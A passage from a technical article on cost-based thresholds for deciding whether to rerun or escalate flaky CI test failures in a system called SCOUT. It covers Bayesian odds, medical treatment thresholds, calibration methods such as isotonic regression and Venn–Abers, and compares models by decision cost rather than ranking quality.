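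### Evidence and the base rate

The base rate, the share of all failures that are flaky, doesn't appear in the formula for τ\*. It affects the decision through p. To separate the base rate from the evidence about a particular failure, it helps to write the rule in odds, the probability that the failure is flaky divided by the probability that it is persistent:

p / (1 − p) ≥ (c_auto + c_fp) / (c_fn − c_auto) = 1.15 / 7.85 = 0.146.

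By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs among flaky failures than among persistent ones. Writing π for the base rate, the rule becomes

**rerun if the likelihood ratio ≥ [(c_auto + c_fp) / (c_fn − c_auto)] × [(1 − π) / π].**

Developers of speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the expected person, use a threshold of the same form. *Out of a hundred trials* (2021) gives the likelihood-ratio threshold as the cost of a false acceptance divided by the cost of a miss, multiplied by the odds against a match.

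With SCOUT's costs, the evidence that justifies a rerun varies greatly with the base rate:

| Base rate | Odds of flakiness before any evidence | Smallest likelihood ratio that justifies a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (invented) | 0.02 | 7.2 |
| 12.6% (SCOUT's main benchmark) | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| 25% (TELUS) | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 53% (Mozilla) | 1.13 | 0.13 |

Suppose a jump in network delay precedes 30% of flaky failures and 10% of persistent ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. At SCOUT's base rate, a failure with such a jump has a 0.30 probability of being flaky, which is above the threshold of 0.128, so the system should rerun it. At a base rate of 2%, the probability is only 0.06, which is below the same threshold, so the system should escalate. At TELUS's base rate, a rerun could be worthwhile even if the jump were twice as common among persistent failures as among flaky ones.

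SCOUT's benchmark is unusual in that its base rate of 0.126 almost equals the threshold of 0.128. Without any evidence, the two actions therefore cost nearly the same, with always rerunning at 1.02 units per failure and always escalating at 1.00, so even weak evidence can change the best action. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) shows that acting on a correct likelihood ratio lowers the expected cost compared with acting on the base rate alone.

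Some texts change the threshold when the base rate changes. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives the example of a model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives and then used where positives are four times as common as negatives. If both errors cost the same, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.2. This is consistent with the formula because the model's scores are still probabilities for the old population, and an old score of 0.2 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5 in the new one. A team can correct either the threshold or the scores, but correcting both would count the change twice.

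Elkan's formula corrects the scores by multiplying their odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old base-rate odds. It is valid if only the mix of flaky and persistent failures has changed, and each kind looks the same as before. The correction can be large. In the TiDB experiment, 57% of failures were flaky. A score of 0.50 from a model calibrated on those failures would correspond to only a 0.098 probability that a failure is flaky where the flaky share is 12.6%, which is low enough to escalate. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) makes the same point about medical studies that recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people, since the proportions in the sample do not indicate the base rate in the population.

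Another option is to keep the threshold at 0.5 and change the training data. For SCOUT's costs, Elkan's formula multiplies the number of persistent failures in the training set by 0.146, which would cut the benchmark's 3,218 to about 471. Elkan advises against this, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. It is better to train on the data as they are and apply the cost-based threshold to the resulting probabilities, which also avoids retraining the model each time a cost changes.

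### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a threshold for this decision in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as

P_t = 1 / (1 + B/H),

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above P_t.

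Treatment corresponds to a rerun and disease to flakiness, so B is 7.85, the saving from rerunning a flaky failure, and H is 1.15, the cost of rerunning a persistent one. The threshold is 1/(1 + 6.83), which is again 0.128. The automation overhead, c_auto, corresponds to a treatment cost, such as the risk of complications. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list as one of the model's assumptions that this cost is the same for the sick and the healthy. It adds to H and reduces B, just as c_auto adds 0.15 to the cost of rerunning a persistent failure and takes 0.15 from the saving on a flaky one.

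Flores and colleagues trace their cost model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by Anders Ångström, which gives a simpler version of the rule. Acting on a warning has a cost C, and failing to act before bad weather leads to a loss L, so acting is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather is at least C/L. The triage formula reduces to this rule when c_fp is zero, meaning that delaying a diagnosis does no harm. For SCOUT, the threshold would then be 0.15/8, or about 2%.

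The medical model has had limited use. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, one reason is that its thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from those at which doctors actually treat. They trace part of the gap to double counting. For a patient who has had a blood clot, for example, the "disease" a doctor wants to prevent may be another clot, which is also the harm that treatment is supposed to avert. The risk of a clot then enters the calculation twice, as the probability and in the benefit of treatment.

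A triage team can make a similar mistake by estimating c_fn as the total effort wasted on flaky failures divided by the number of all escalations. If a quarter of the escalated failures are flaky, a true cost of 8 per flaky failure appears as 2. The formula then multiplies this average by p, which counts the chance of flakiness twice and raises the threshold from 0.128 to 0.38. The divisor should be the number of escalated flaky failures.

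Gouvernet and colleagues observe that people accept this kind of reasoning more readily for populations than for individual patients. That favours using it in CI, where one rule handles thousands of failures and the team bears the combined losses.

### What the derivation assumes

If p is the true probability that the failure is flaky, as the algebra assumes, the threshold should need no further tuning. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), using the formula's threshold with a calibrated model gave an error cost of 0.248 per item, compared with 0.234 for a threshold fitted to data. The formula's threshold gave a much higher error cost with a poorly calibrated model.

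The derivation also assumes that the costs are known, but they can differ between failures. If the system can tell, at the time of the decision, that a failure is blocking a release, it can calculate a separate threshold for that failure. Elkan gives a credit card example in which refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the price, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole price. The bank should refuse a $10 purchase if the probability of fraud is at least 40%, a $100 purchase if it is at least 15%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is at least 4%.

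If the system cannot distinguish high-cost failures from low-cost ones in advance, it should use the mean cost, because a median would leave out the rare long delays that add to the total. A team more concerned about a disastrous week than a slightly higher yearly total may prefer the threshold derived in *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), which has the same form but uses average costs in the worst scenarios.

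Another assumption is that each decision can be made separately. This doesn't hold when machines are scarce, because rerunning one job leaves less capacity for others. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) notes that the cost-based threshold depends only on the cost table, so it has to be modified when resources are limited. The excess-cost formula suggests how to modify it for triage. Rerunning a failure saves 9·(p − τ\*) units compared with escalating it. If all the jobs need the same machine time, the system should therefore rerun the failures with the highest probabilities first and stop when it runs out of machines or reaches τ\*. The assumption also doesn't hold when failures share a cause, since one investigation may explain them all.

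The rule covers only two actions. A third action would require more than one threshold, as *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) shows for a doctor who can also order a test.

The system makes one decision, using the evidence it has at the time. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, study doctors who can instead gather more evidence and decide later. Waiting is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the cost of the eventual decision by more than the cost of waiting. In four sets of patient records, the fuller information was sometimes worth waiting for, but not always.

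More evidence is worth most near the threshold, even though a wrong action costs least there. At p = 0.128, either action costs 1.02 units on average. If the system could identify flaky failures with certainty, it would rerun only those, at an average cost of 0.02 units, so certainty would be worth about one unit. It would be worth 0.31 units for failure A and about 0.35 for failure C. If collecting another 30 seconds of telemetry cost half a unit, it would never be worthwhile for A or C. It might be for a failure like D, if the telemetry came close to establishing whether the failure was flaky.

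## Turning scores into probabilities that can be trusted at the threshold

SCOUT's raw scores show why a correct threshold isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues trained State LR, the telemetry model, on the earliest 60% of the failures in their main benchmark, set aside the next 20% for calibration, and tested on the latest 20%, or 736 failures. Applying the 0.128 threshold to the raw scores gave a decision cost of 765.4 units. Always rerunning would give the same total if 81 of the failures were flaky and 655 persistent (736 × 0.15 for the reruns, plus 655 for the delayed diagnoses). Another method in the paper reran every failure and also had a decision cost of 765.4. Apparently every raw score was above the threshold, so the classifier had no effect on the decisions. With that split, always escalating would have had a lower decision cost, at 81 × 8 = 648 units.

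Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the scores were so high. Training a model as if flaky and persistent failures were equally common would produce scores like these, and Elkan advises against this kind of rebalancing. Calibration can correct the scores without retraining the model, by using past failures to map each score to a probability.

### What calibration guarantees

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, define a classifier as calibrated if, for every score s,

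P(flaky | score = s) = s.

The scores must match the frequencies at every value the classifier gives, not only on average.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees for anyone who treats calibrated scores as true probabilities. The first, "no surprises", is that the average cost predicted from the scores equals the average cost that results. If 100 failures score 0.20, a team using SCOUT's costs will predict a total cost of 95 units for rerunning them, and the actual total will be 95 units on average. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of turning the same scores into actions has a lower expected cost than comparing them with τ\*.

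Neither guarantee makes the classifier informative. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that predicting the overall average for every case is perfectly calibrated. In SCOUT's benchmark, that would mean a score of 0.126 for every failure, just below the threshold, so the system would always escalate. Two calibrated classifiers can also give the same failure different scores. A model that measures network delay might score it 0.30, while a model that uses only the workload scores it 0.10. Both scores can be correct, because each is an average over a different group of failures that the model cannot distinguish.

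A single threshold needs less than full calibration. In this invented example, all four scores are too high, but only one leads to the wrong action at 0.128:

| Score | Actual flaky share | Action from the score | Best action | Excess cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | escalate | escalate | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | rerun | escalate | 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | rerun | rerun | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | rerun | rerun | 0 |

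If the score and the actual share are always on the same side of τ\*, the score leads the team to the right action at that threshold, although its cost forecasts may still be wrong. Whether this condition holds also depends on the costs, because they set the threshold. At the threshold of 0.56 worked out earlier for failures that hold up a release, the score in the second row would lead to the right action and the score in the last row to the wrong one.

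### Measuring the error in the scores

The next examples use eight invented failures, in order of their raw scores:

| Failure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Flaky? (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between scores and frequencies. Since few failures share exactly the same score, the usual method sorts them into bins and compares averages:

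ECE = Σ (failures in bin / all failures) × |flaky share in bin − mean score in bin|.

With two bins divided at 0.5, failures 1 to 4 have a mean score of 0.29 and a flaky share of 0.25, a gap of 0.04. Failures 5 to 8 have a mean score of 0.70 and a flaky share of 0.50, a gap of 0.20. Each bin holds half the failures, so the ECE is 0.12.

The result depends heavily on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, each of these failures falls in its own bin, and the ECE is 0.35. Wider bins let errors cancel, while narrow ones hold too few failures to give a reliable share. Gopalan and colleagues note that, in general, no finite sample is large enough to estimate the exact, unbinned ECE.

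The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting flaky as 1 and persistent as 0. Failure 1 contributes 0.15² = 0.0225, failure 4 contributes (1 − 0.45)² = 0.3025, and the average over all eight is 0.158. Lower is better. (Brier's original version also counts the error for the other class, which doubles the figure.)

Silva Filho and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration loss, which comes from scores that don't match the observed frequencies, and refinement loss, which comes from giving the same score to failures with different outcomes. A constant score of 0.375, the flaky share of the eight failures, has no calibration loss and an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.234, worse than that of the raw scores. Because of cases like this, they recommend reporting ECE together with a measure like the Brier score. SCOUT's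 raw scores had both a poor ECE and a poor Brier score. When Zhu and colleagues trained State LR on the earliest 80% of failures, its Brier score on the rest was 0.226, about twice what a constant score of 0.126 would get if the flaky share among them matched the benchmark's overall share.

### Fitting a curve

Recalibration needs a calibration set, made up of failures with known outcomes that the team did not use to train the classifier. A classifier usually looks more accurate on its training data than on new failures, so a correction learned from that data would be too small. If data are scarce, Platt's method splits them into three parts, trains a classifier on two, and learns a correction from its scores on the third. It repeats this until each part has been held out once, then gives each new failure the average of the probabilities from the three corrected classifiers.

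Platt also devised sigmoid scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·s + b))).

This is a logistic regression with the score as its only input. Fitting chooses the w and b with the lowest log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the curve gave to the outcome that occurred. Platt designed the method for classifiers whose scores can be any number. When applied directly to scores between 0 and 1, the curve tends to push them away from the middle. This helps if the classifier is too cautious but not if it is overconfident, and it can spoil scores that were already calibrated.

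Silva Filho and colleagues suggest converting such scores to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), before fitting the curve. Changing b then multiplies all the odds by the same factor. With w = 1 and b = −1.94, that factor is 0.144. Elkan's correction gives the same factor for a model trained on equal numbers of flaky and persistent failures but used where 12.6% are flaky. It turns a raw score of 0.50 into 0.126 and one of 0.70 into 0.25. If this mismatch made SCOUT's scores too high, the right cutoff for the raw scores would have been about 0.5.

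Beta calibration adds a third number, so that the curve can treat low and high scores differently. It converts a score s into the odds

e^c · s^a / (1 − s)^b.

When a and b are equal, this is sigmoid scaling of the log-odds. When both are 1 and c is 0, the scores don't change. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, a score of 0.20 drops to 0.05, but a score of 0.80 drops only to 0.76. Being able to adjust low and high scores differently helps when the threshold is near one end of the scale, as SCOUT's is.

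### Isotonic regression by hand

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm sorts the outcomes by score, replaces each pair of neighbours that breaks this rule with its average, and repeats until no violations remain.

The first violation among the eight failures is at failures 4 and 5, where a flaky failure comes before a persistent one. Pooling them gives both a value of 1/2. That is higher than failure 6's value of 0, so all three go into one block with a value of 1/3. The next value is 1, so the sequence is in order and the algorithm stops.

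| Failure | Raw score | Outcome | After first pooling | Final value | Action at 0.128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | escalate |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | escalate |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | escalate |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | rerun |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | rerun |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | rerun |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | rerun |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 1 | rerun |

All eight raw scores are above 0.128, so the uncalibrated rule would rerun everything, at a cost of 8 × 0.15 + 5 = 6.2 units. The recalibrated rule reruns five failures, two of them persistent, at a cost of 2.75 units. The Brier score falls from 0.158 to 0.083, and the remaining 0.083 is all refinement loss from the middle block. The algorithm learned from these same failures, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

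If a new failure's raw score falls between two of these, common implementations draw a straight line between the neighbouring values. The probability therefore rises from 0 at a raw score of 0.34 to 1/3 at 0.45, passing 0.128 at about 0.38. Comparing the probability with 0.128 is then the same as comparing the raw score with about 0.38.

The values of exactly 0 and 1 are a weakness. Failures 1 to 3 get a probability of zero because all three were persistent, but a group that was really 30% flaky would produce three persistent failures about a third of the time. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compared calibration methods on 15 datasets using a measure of risky overconfidence. The scores were risky on 11 datasets after isotonic regression, 6 without recalibration and 3 after sigmoid scaling. Replacing 0 and 1 with values slightly inside them is a common remedy that prevents infinite log loss, but it doesn't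 change any action at a threshold of 0.128. For triage, a false 0 does harm if the group's true flaky share is above the threshold, while a false 1 for a group that is really 60% flaky does no harm because both values lead to the same action.

Isotonic regression also gives every failure in a block the same value. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes that sigmoid scaling and beta calibration keep the original ranking, while isotonic regression can disturb it by creating ties. Ties don't affect a comparison with one threshold, but they matter if machines are scarce and the system should rerun the most promising failures first.

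### Venn–Abers: asking both ways

Venn–Abers prediction shows how much an isotonic result depends on a few cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes the procedure. For each new failure, the procedure adds it to the calibration set with the label "persistent", runs isotonic regression, and records the failure's value as p₀. It then changes the label to "flaky", runs the regression again, and records the new value as p₁.

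Suppose a ninth failure scores 0.30. If we label it persistent, it joins the block at the bottom, so p₀ is 0. If we label it flaky, it breaks the order with failure 3, and the pooling continues until it reaches failure 6. Two of the five failures in that block are flaky, so p₁ is 0.4. The threshold of 0.128 lies between p₀ and p₁, so the eight past failures aren't enough to decide between rerunning and escalating. Plain isotonic regression would have given only the 0, which doesn't show this uncertainty.

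The system still has to act. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives a formula for combining the pair:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

Here the result is 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, so the system would rerun the failure that plain isotonic regression would escalate.

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced the method after other researchers had found that isotonic regression sometimes gives poorly calibrated results. If new failures come from the same population as the old ones, the method guarantees that whichever of the two values matches the failure's actual outcome is calibrated, but nobody knows which value that is at the time of the decision. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* says the interval between them is certain to contain the true probability, which is a stronger claim than the guarantee supports. The interval narrows quickly as the calibration set grows, according to *Self-Calibrating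 Conformal Prediction* (2024). Running two regressions for every failure would be slow, but *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) gives faster versions.

### Lower calibration error, higher cost

Zhu and colleagues applied these methods to State LR's scores and compared the results with 0.128 on the 736 test failures:

| Method | Decision cost | ECE |
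|---|---|---|
| None | 765.4 | 0.337 |
| Sigmoid scaling | 538.4 | 0.006 |
| Beta calibration | 524.7 | 0.016 |
| Venn–Abers | 501.5 | 0.019 |
| Isotonic regression | 496.9 | 0.017 |

All four methods also cost less than always escalating, which cost 648 units. Isotonic regression cost 23% less and sigmoid scaling 17% less. Sigmoid scaling had the highest cost of the four, even though it had by far the lowest ECE.

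Neither sigmoid scaling nor isotonic regression reverses the order of the raw scores, so applying the probability threshold after either one amounts to a single cutoff on those scores. The whole cost difference of 41.5 units comes from the failures with scores between the two cutoffs. Calibration errors elsewhere raise the ECE but don't affect the cost.

The ECE can also miss errors that do affect the cost. Zhu and colleagues used ten bins. If the bins were equally wide, one covered scores from 0.1 to 0.2, a range that includes the threshold. Suppose half the failures in that bin score 0.135 and are 10% flaky, and the other half score 0.18 and are 21.5% flaky. The mean score and the flaky share are both 0.1575, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the system reruns the first group when it should escalate it.

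Another of their results suggests that something like this happened. When they doubled the automation overhead, the threshold rose to 0.144 and the cost with sigmoid scaling fell to 533.5, even though each rerun cost twice as much. At the original overhead, a cutoff of 0.144 would have been cheaper still. The failures that sigmoid scaling scored between 0.128 and 0.144 must therefore have been flaky less than 12.8% of the time, so its scores were too high near the threshold despite an ECE of 0.006.

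This is only weak evidence that isotonic regression is the better method in general. The difference of 41.5 units equals the cost of about five needless escalations, in a test set with 81 flaky failures. When the overhead was doubled, sigmoid scaling had a slightly lower cost than isotonic regression (533.5 against 537.1). Across a grid of cost settings, isotonic regression had the lowest cost in 71% of cases and sigmoid scaling in the other 29%. Uncalibrated scores never had the lowest cost. In the GitHub Actions data, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than beta calibration (0.030 against 0.039) but a higher cost (608 against 589).

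SCOUT therefore chooses its calibration method by decision cost. It repeatedly splits the calibration set, fits each candidate method on one part, and measures that method's cost at τ\* on the other. It then selects the method with the lowest average cost plus a penalty for variation across splits. On this benchmark, it chose isotonic regression.

### Calibration decision loss

In 2024, Hu and Wu proposed calibration decision loss, a measure closer to what a decision maker cares about. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes it as the worst loss that miscalibration can cause anyone who trusts the scores. For one cost table, the loss is the cost of acting on the scores minus the cost of acting on the actual frequency behind each score. If the four groups in the first table of this section are equally common, the loss at SCOUT's costs is 0.70/4, or 0.175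 units per failure, all of it from the group that scored 0.20. Calibration decision loss is the largest such loss over all cost tables whose costs stay within a fixed range.

On the scale that Gopalan and colleagues use, it is at least the square of the exact ECE and at most twice the ECE. A low exact ECE therefore limits the loss for every decision maker, but a high one does not necessarily harm any particular team. For SCOUT's costs, the excess-cost formula limits the avoidable loss to 9 × ECE per failure. If sigmoid scaling's exact ECE were 0.006, the limit would be 0.054 units per failure, or about 40 units over the whole test set. Isotonic regression saved 41.5 units. Either almost all of sigmoid scaling's error was of the most costly kind or, more plausibly, binning left some of it out of the estimate.

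Some newer calibration measures are designed to ignore small differences between scores. Smooth calibration error lets errors at nearly equal scores cancel, which makes it easy to estimate and stable when a score changes slightly. Hartline and colleagues show the drawback with a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, all of them dry, and 49.99% on the other half, all of them rainy. Both forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of 50%, which would be calibrated, so the smooth error is tiny. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

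The same could happen at SCOUT's threshold. Suppose half the failures score 0.129 and none of them are flaky, while the other half score 0.127 and 25.6% of them are flaky. The system reruns the first group and escalates the second, at an average cost of 1.60 units per failure, whereas doing the opposite would cost an average of 0.45 units.

Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to each score before comparing it with the threshold. In the triage example, the noise would make each action about equally likely for both groups, and the average cost would drop to about 1.02. They show that if the average distance from calibrated scores is ε, noise can limit the decision loss to roughly the square root of ε. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to a wider range of comparisons and confirms that, without noise,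 a predictor with almost no smooth calibration error can lose on every decision. Noise is useful when a team knows little more than that its smooth calibration error is low, but a team with labelled failures can usually do better by correcting the scores near the threshold.

Gopalan and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a strong reason to use isotonic regression for that correction. They prove that isotonic regression, fitted with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, achieves the lowest cost on the fitting data of any adjustment that keeps the scores in order. The same fit is optimal for every cost table. On new failures from the same population, its cost can exceed the lowest achievable by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows, and halving that margin takes about four times as much data.

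The guarantee covers only adjustments that keep the scores in order. In the example with scores of 0.127 and 0.129, isotonic regression would pool the two groups and give every failure 0.128, leaving the cost at about 1.02. Lowering the cost to 0.45 requires reversing the order. Binning can do that by sorting the scores into bins with equal numbers of failures and replacing each score with the flaky share of its bin. The paper gives a guarantee for binning too, but the data it requires grows much faster as the permitted error shrinks.

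### Searching for the cheapest cutoff

A team can also keep the scores unchanged and choose the cutoff that would have had the lowest total cost on past failures. Sheng and Ling (2006), in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, try every score in the data as a cutoff, add up the cost of the resulting decisions, and keep the cutoff with the lowest total. To avoid choosing a cutoff that suits only the training data, they divide the data into ten parts and score each part with a model trained on the other nine. If two cutoffs tie, they prefer the one whose neighbours also have low costs, since a small shift would then do less harm.

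They tested this with decision trees on 12 datasets, at cost ratios from 2:1 to 20:1. The searched cutoff beat the formula's threshold on nine datasets and tied on one. But they applied the formula to uncalibrated scores, which are on a different scale from the threshold, so the result doesn't count against the formula. They did not test the formula with recalibrated scores.

Searching for a cutoff amounts to recalibrating at a single point. If the search selects a raw score of t, the team is treating t as a probability of τ\*, but the other scores remain uncalibrated. For the eight failures, the lowest cost is 2.75 units, which any cutoff above 0.34 and up to 0.45 achieves. Isotonic regression has the same cost. Gopalan and colleagues' theorem implies that the two methods will always have equal costs on the data used to fit them. If Zhu and colleagues had searched SCOUT's calibration set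 for the lowest-cost raw cutoff, they should have found almost the same rule as isotonic regression gave them.

The search needs no curve and works even if the scores don't resemble probabilities, and the finished system stores only one number. The search can also use the recorded cost of each past failure instead of an average. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a fitted threshold did slightly better than the formula even with a calibrated model.

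The search for a cutoff has to be repeated whenever the costs change, whereas calibration, as Silva Filho and colleagues put it, "only needs to be done once". Suppose c_fn drops from 8 to 2 because developers have a new tool that recognises flaky failures quickly. The cost-based threshold rises to 1.15/3, or 0.383. The isotonic values are still valid, and the middle block, at 1/3, is now below the threshold, so the system reruns only failures 7 and 8, at a cost of 2.30. A searched cutoff of 0.45 would still rerun five failures and cost 2.75 until somebody repeated the search.

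Repeating the search takes little computing if the team has kept its old scores and outcomes. It becomes awkward when costs differ between failures, because failures that block a release and overnight failures would need different cutoffs. The team also can't calculate a rerun's expected savings from a cutoff alone, and it needs that figure when machines are scarce.

### How much data each method needs

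Only failures near the threshold show where the cutoff should be, unless the method makes an assumption about the rest of the curve. Suppose 100 past failures have raw scores close to the cutoff and their true flaky share is 12.8%. The sample share will usually be between 6% and 19%. With 1,000 such failures, the range narrows to about 11% to 15%. Small errors do little harm here, since rerunning a group that is really 10% flaky wastes only 0.25 units per failure.

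The cutoff search relies on the same local evidence as isotonic regression, so it doesn't need noticeably less data. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) sets a minimum of 200 calibration cases for isotonic regression. That is a low minimum for a triage team, because at SCOUT's base rate 200 failures would include only about 25 flaky ones. SCOUT's own calibration set had 736 failures, about 92 of them flaky if the base rate held.

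Sigmoid scaling and beta calibration can work with fewer failures because they estimate only two or three numbers, and every failure helps determine the whole curve. For example, a failure that scored 0.70 affects the estimate at 0.128. This makes the result steadier in a small sample, but if the curve has the wrong shape, more data won't remove the error. SCOUT favors the smoother methods when calibration data are scarce, for the same reason. A team that is unsure whether it has enough data for isotonic regression can run Venn–Abers on recent failures and count how often p₀ and p₁ fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If that happens often, the team should use a smoother curve or collect more outcomes.

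## Choosing between models: why ranking quality is not enough

A team that has a threshold and a way to calibrate scores still has to choose the model that produces them. Researchers often compare classifiers by how well their scores rank the cases, but a model can rank cases well and still lead to decisions with high error costs.

### Two measures of order

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flaky failure scores higher than a randomly chosen persistent one, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives 0.5. It is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of flaky failures rerun against the share of persistent failures rerun as the cutoff falls from the highest score to the lowest.

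PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which comes from the same sweep. Recall is the share of flaky failures that are rerun, and precision is the share of rerun failures that are flaky. A random order has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the base rate, so values from different datasets aren't comparable. The telemetry model, State LR, was only slightly better than chance in both the TiDB experiment of Zhu and colleagues and their simulated benchmark. Its PR-AUC was 0.623 on the TiDB failures, compared with about 0.57 for a random order, and 0.199 on the simulated failures, compared with about 0.13.

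Neither measure changes if every score passes through a strictly increasing function, one that always turns a higher score into a higher result. For example, squaring scores between 0 and 1 turns 0.20 and 0.40 into 0.04 and 0.16 and keeps the failures in the same order. But the threshold is still 0.128, so the system would escalate the failure that now scores 0.04, which it would have rerun at the original score of 0.20.

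### Same order, different costs

Suppose a model gives each of 100 failures one of two scores. The higher score goes to 40 failures, of which 14 are flaky, and the lower score goes to the other 60, of which 3 are flaky. There are 17 × 83 = 1,411 ways to pair a flaky failure with a persistent one. The flaky failure has the higher score in 14 × 57 = 798 pairs, and the two tie in 14 × 26 + 3 × 57 = 535. ROC-AUC counts each tie as half, so it is (798 + 267.5)/1,411, or 0.755, whatever the values of the two scores.

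| Score of high group | Score of low group | ROC-AUC | Action at 0.128 | Decision cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.755 | rerun the high group only | 56 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.755 | rerun everything | 98 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.755 | escalate everything | 136 |

In the first row, the 40 reruns cost 6 units, the 26 persistent failures among them cost another 26, and the 3 escalated flaky failures cost 24, for a total of 56. The scores in this row match the actual flaky shares. In the other two rows the scores are too high or too low, so the decisions don't benefit from the model's ability to separate the groups. Recalibrating the scores would bring both rows' totals back to 56.

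Calibrated models can also differ in cost in ways a ranking measure doesn't reflect. We call the model in the first row the broad model. A narrow model, tested on the same 100 failures, identifies 6 flaky ones but can't distinguish among the other 94, of which 11 are flaky. Its calibrated scores are 1.00 for the 6 and 0.117 for the 94, so the system reruns the 6 and escalates the rest.

| | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Decision cost |
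|---|---|---|---|
| Broad model | 0.755 | 0.318 | 56.0 |
| Narrow model | 0.676 | 0.463 | 88.9 |

The narrow model has the higher PR-AUC because its top few predictions are all correct. But at a threshold as low as 0.128, the system should rerun many failures that are probably persistent, and the narrow model doesn't distinguish the ones worth rerunning from the rest.

### SCOUT's model comparison

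Zhu and colleagues compared eight models on the 736 test failures of their simulated benchmark. Two were State LR and SDJ-LR, which adds descriptive facts about the run. The others were an additive model that fits a curve to each input, three models built from many decision trees (HistGB, LightGBM and a random forest), and two small neural networks that process the telemetry as a time series.

| Model | PR-AUC | Cost after sigmoid scaling | Cost after isotonic regression |
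|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.236 | 531.0 | 503.0 |
| LightGBM | 0.215 | 575.5 | 534.4 |
| HistGB | 0.209 | 546.1 | 557.2 |
| Convolutional network | 0.201 | 523.0 | 558.9 |
| Recurrent network | 0.197 | 544.5 | 521.2 |
| SDJ-LR | 0.196 | 536.0 | 508.0 |
| State LR | 0.191 | 538.4 | 496.9 |
| Random forest | 0.184 | 570.0 | 547.0 |

HistGB ranked the failures better than State LR (PR-AUC 0.209 against 0.191) but cost 60.3 units more after isotonic regression. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between PR-AUC and cost after isotonic regression was about −0.1, which is practically no relationship. Without calibration, every model cost between 756.9 and 766.9 units, more than the 648 for always escalating. Calibrating any of the eight reduced cost far more than switching models did.

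The evidence that State LR is the best model is weaker. Zhu and colleagues give no error bars, and 60.3 units is the cost of about eight needless escalations. If two equally good models disagreed on 30 of the 81 flaky failures, chance alone would typically separate their costs by about 43 units. After sigmoid scaling, HistGB cost only 7.7 units more than State LR, which is less than the cost of one needless escalation. The convolutional network had the lowest cost after sigmoid scaling and the highest after isotonic regression, so the choice of model depends on the calibration method. State LR is still a sensible choice because it is simple and no model in the table clearly beats it.

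### Cost and hours on GitHub Actions

The GitHub Actions data show the effect of calibration more clearly, because Zhu and colleagues kept the same model and changed only the adjustment to its scores. They also estimated how many hours the decisions would save, using what they call a coarse proxy.

| Adjustment | PR-AUC | Decision cost | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 728.80 | 60.4 |
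| Sigmoid scaling | 0.591 | 606.90 | 51.0 |
| Beta calibration | 0.591 | 589.45 | 62.5 |
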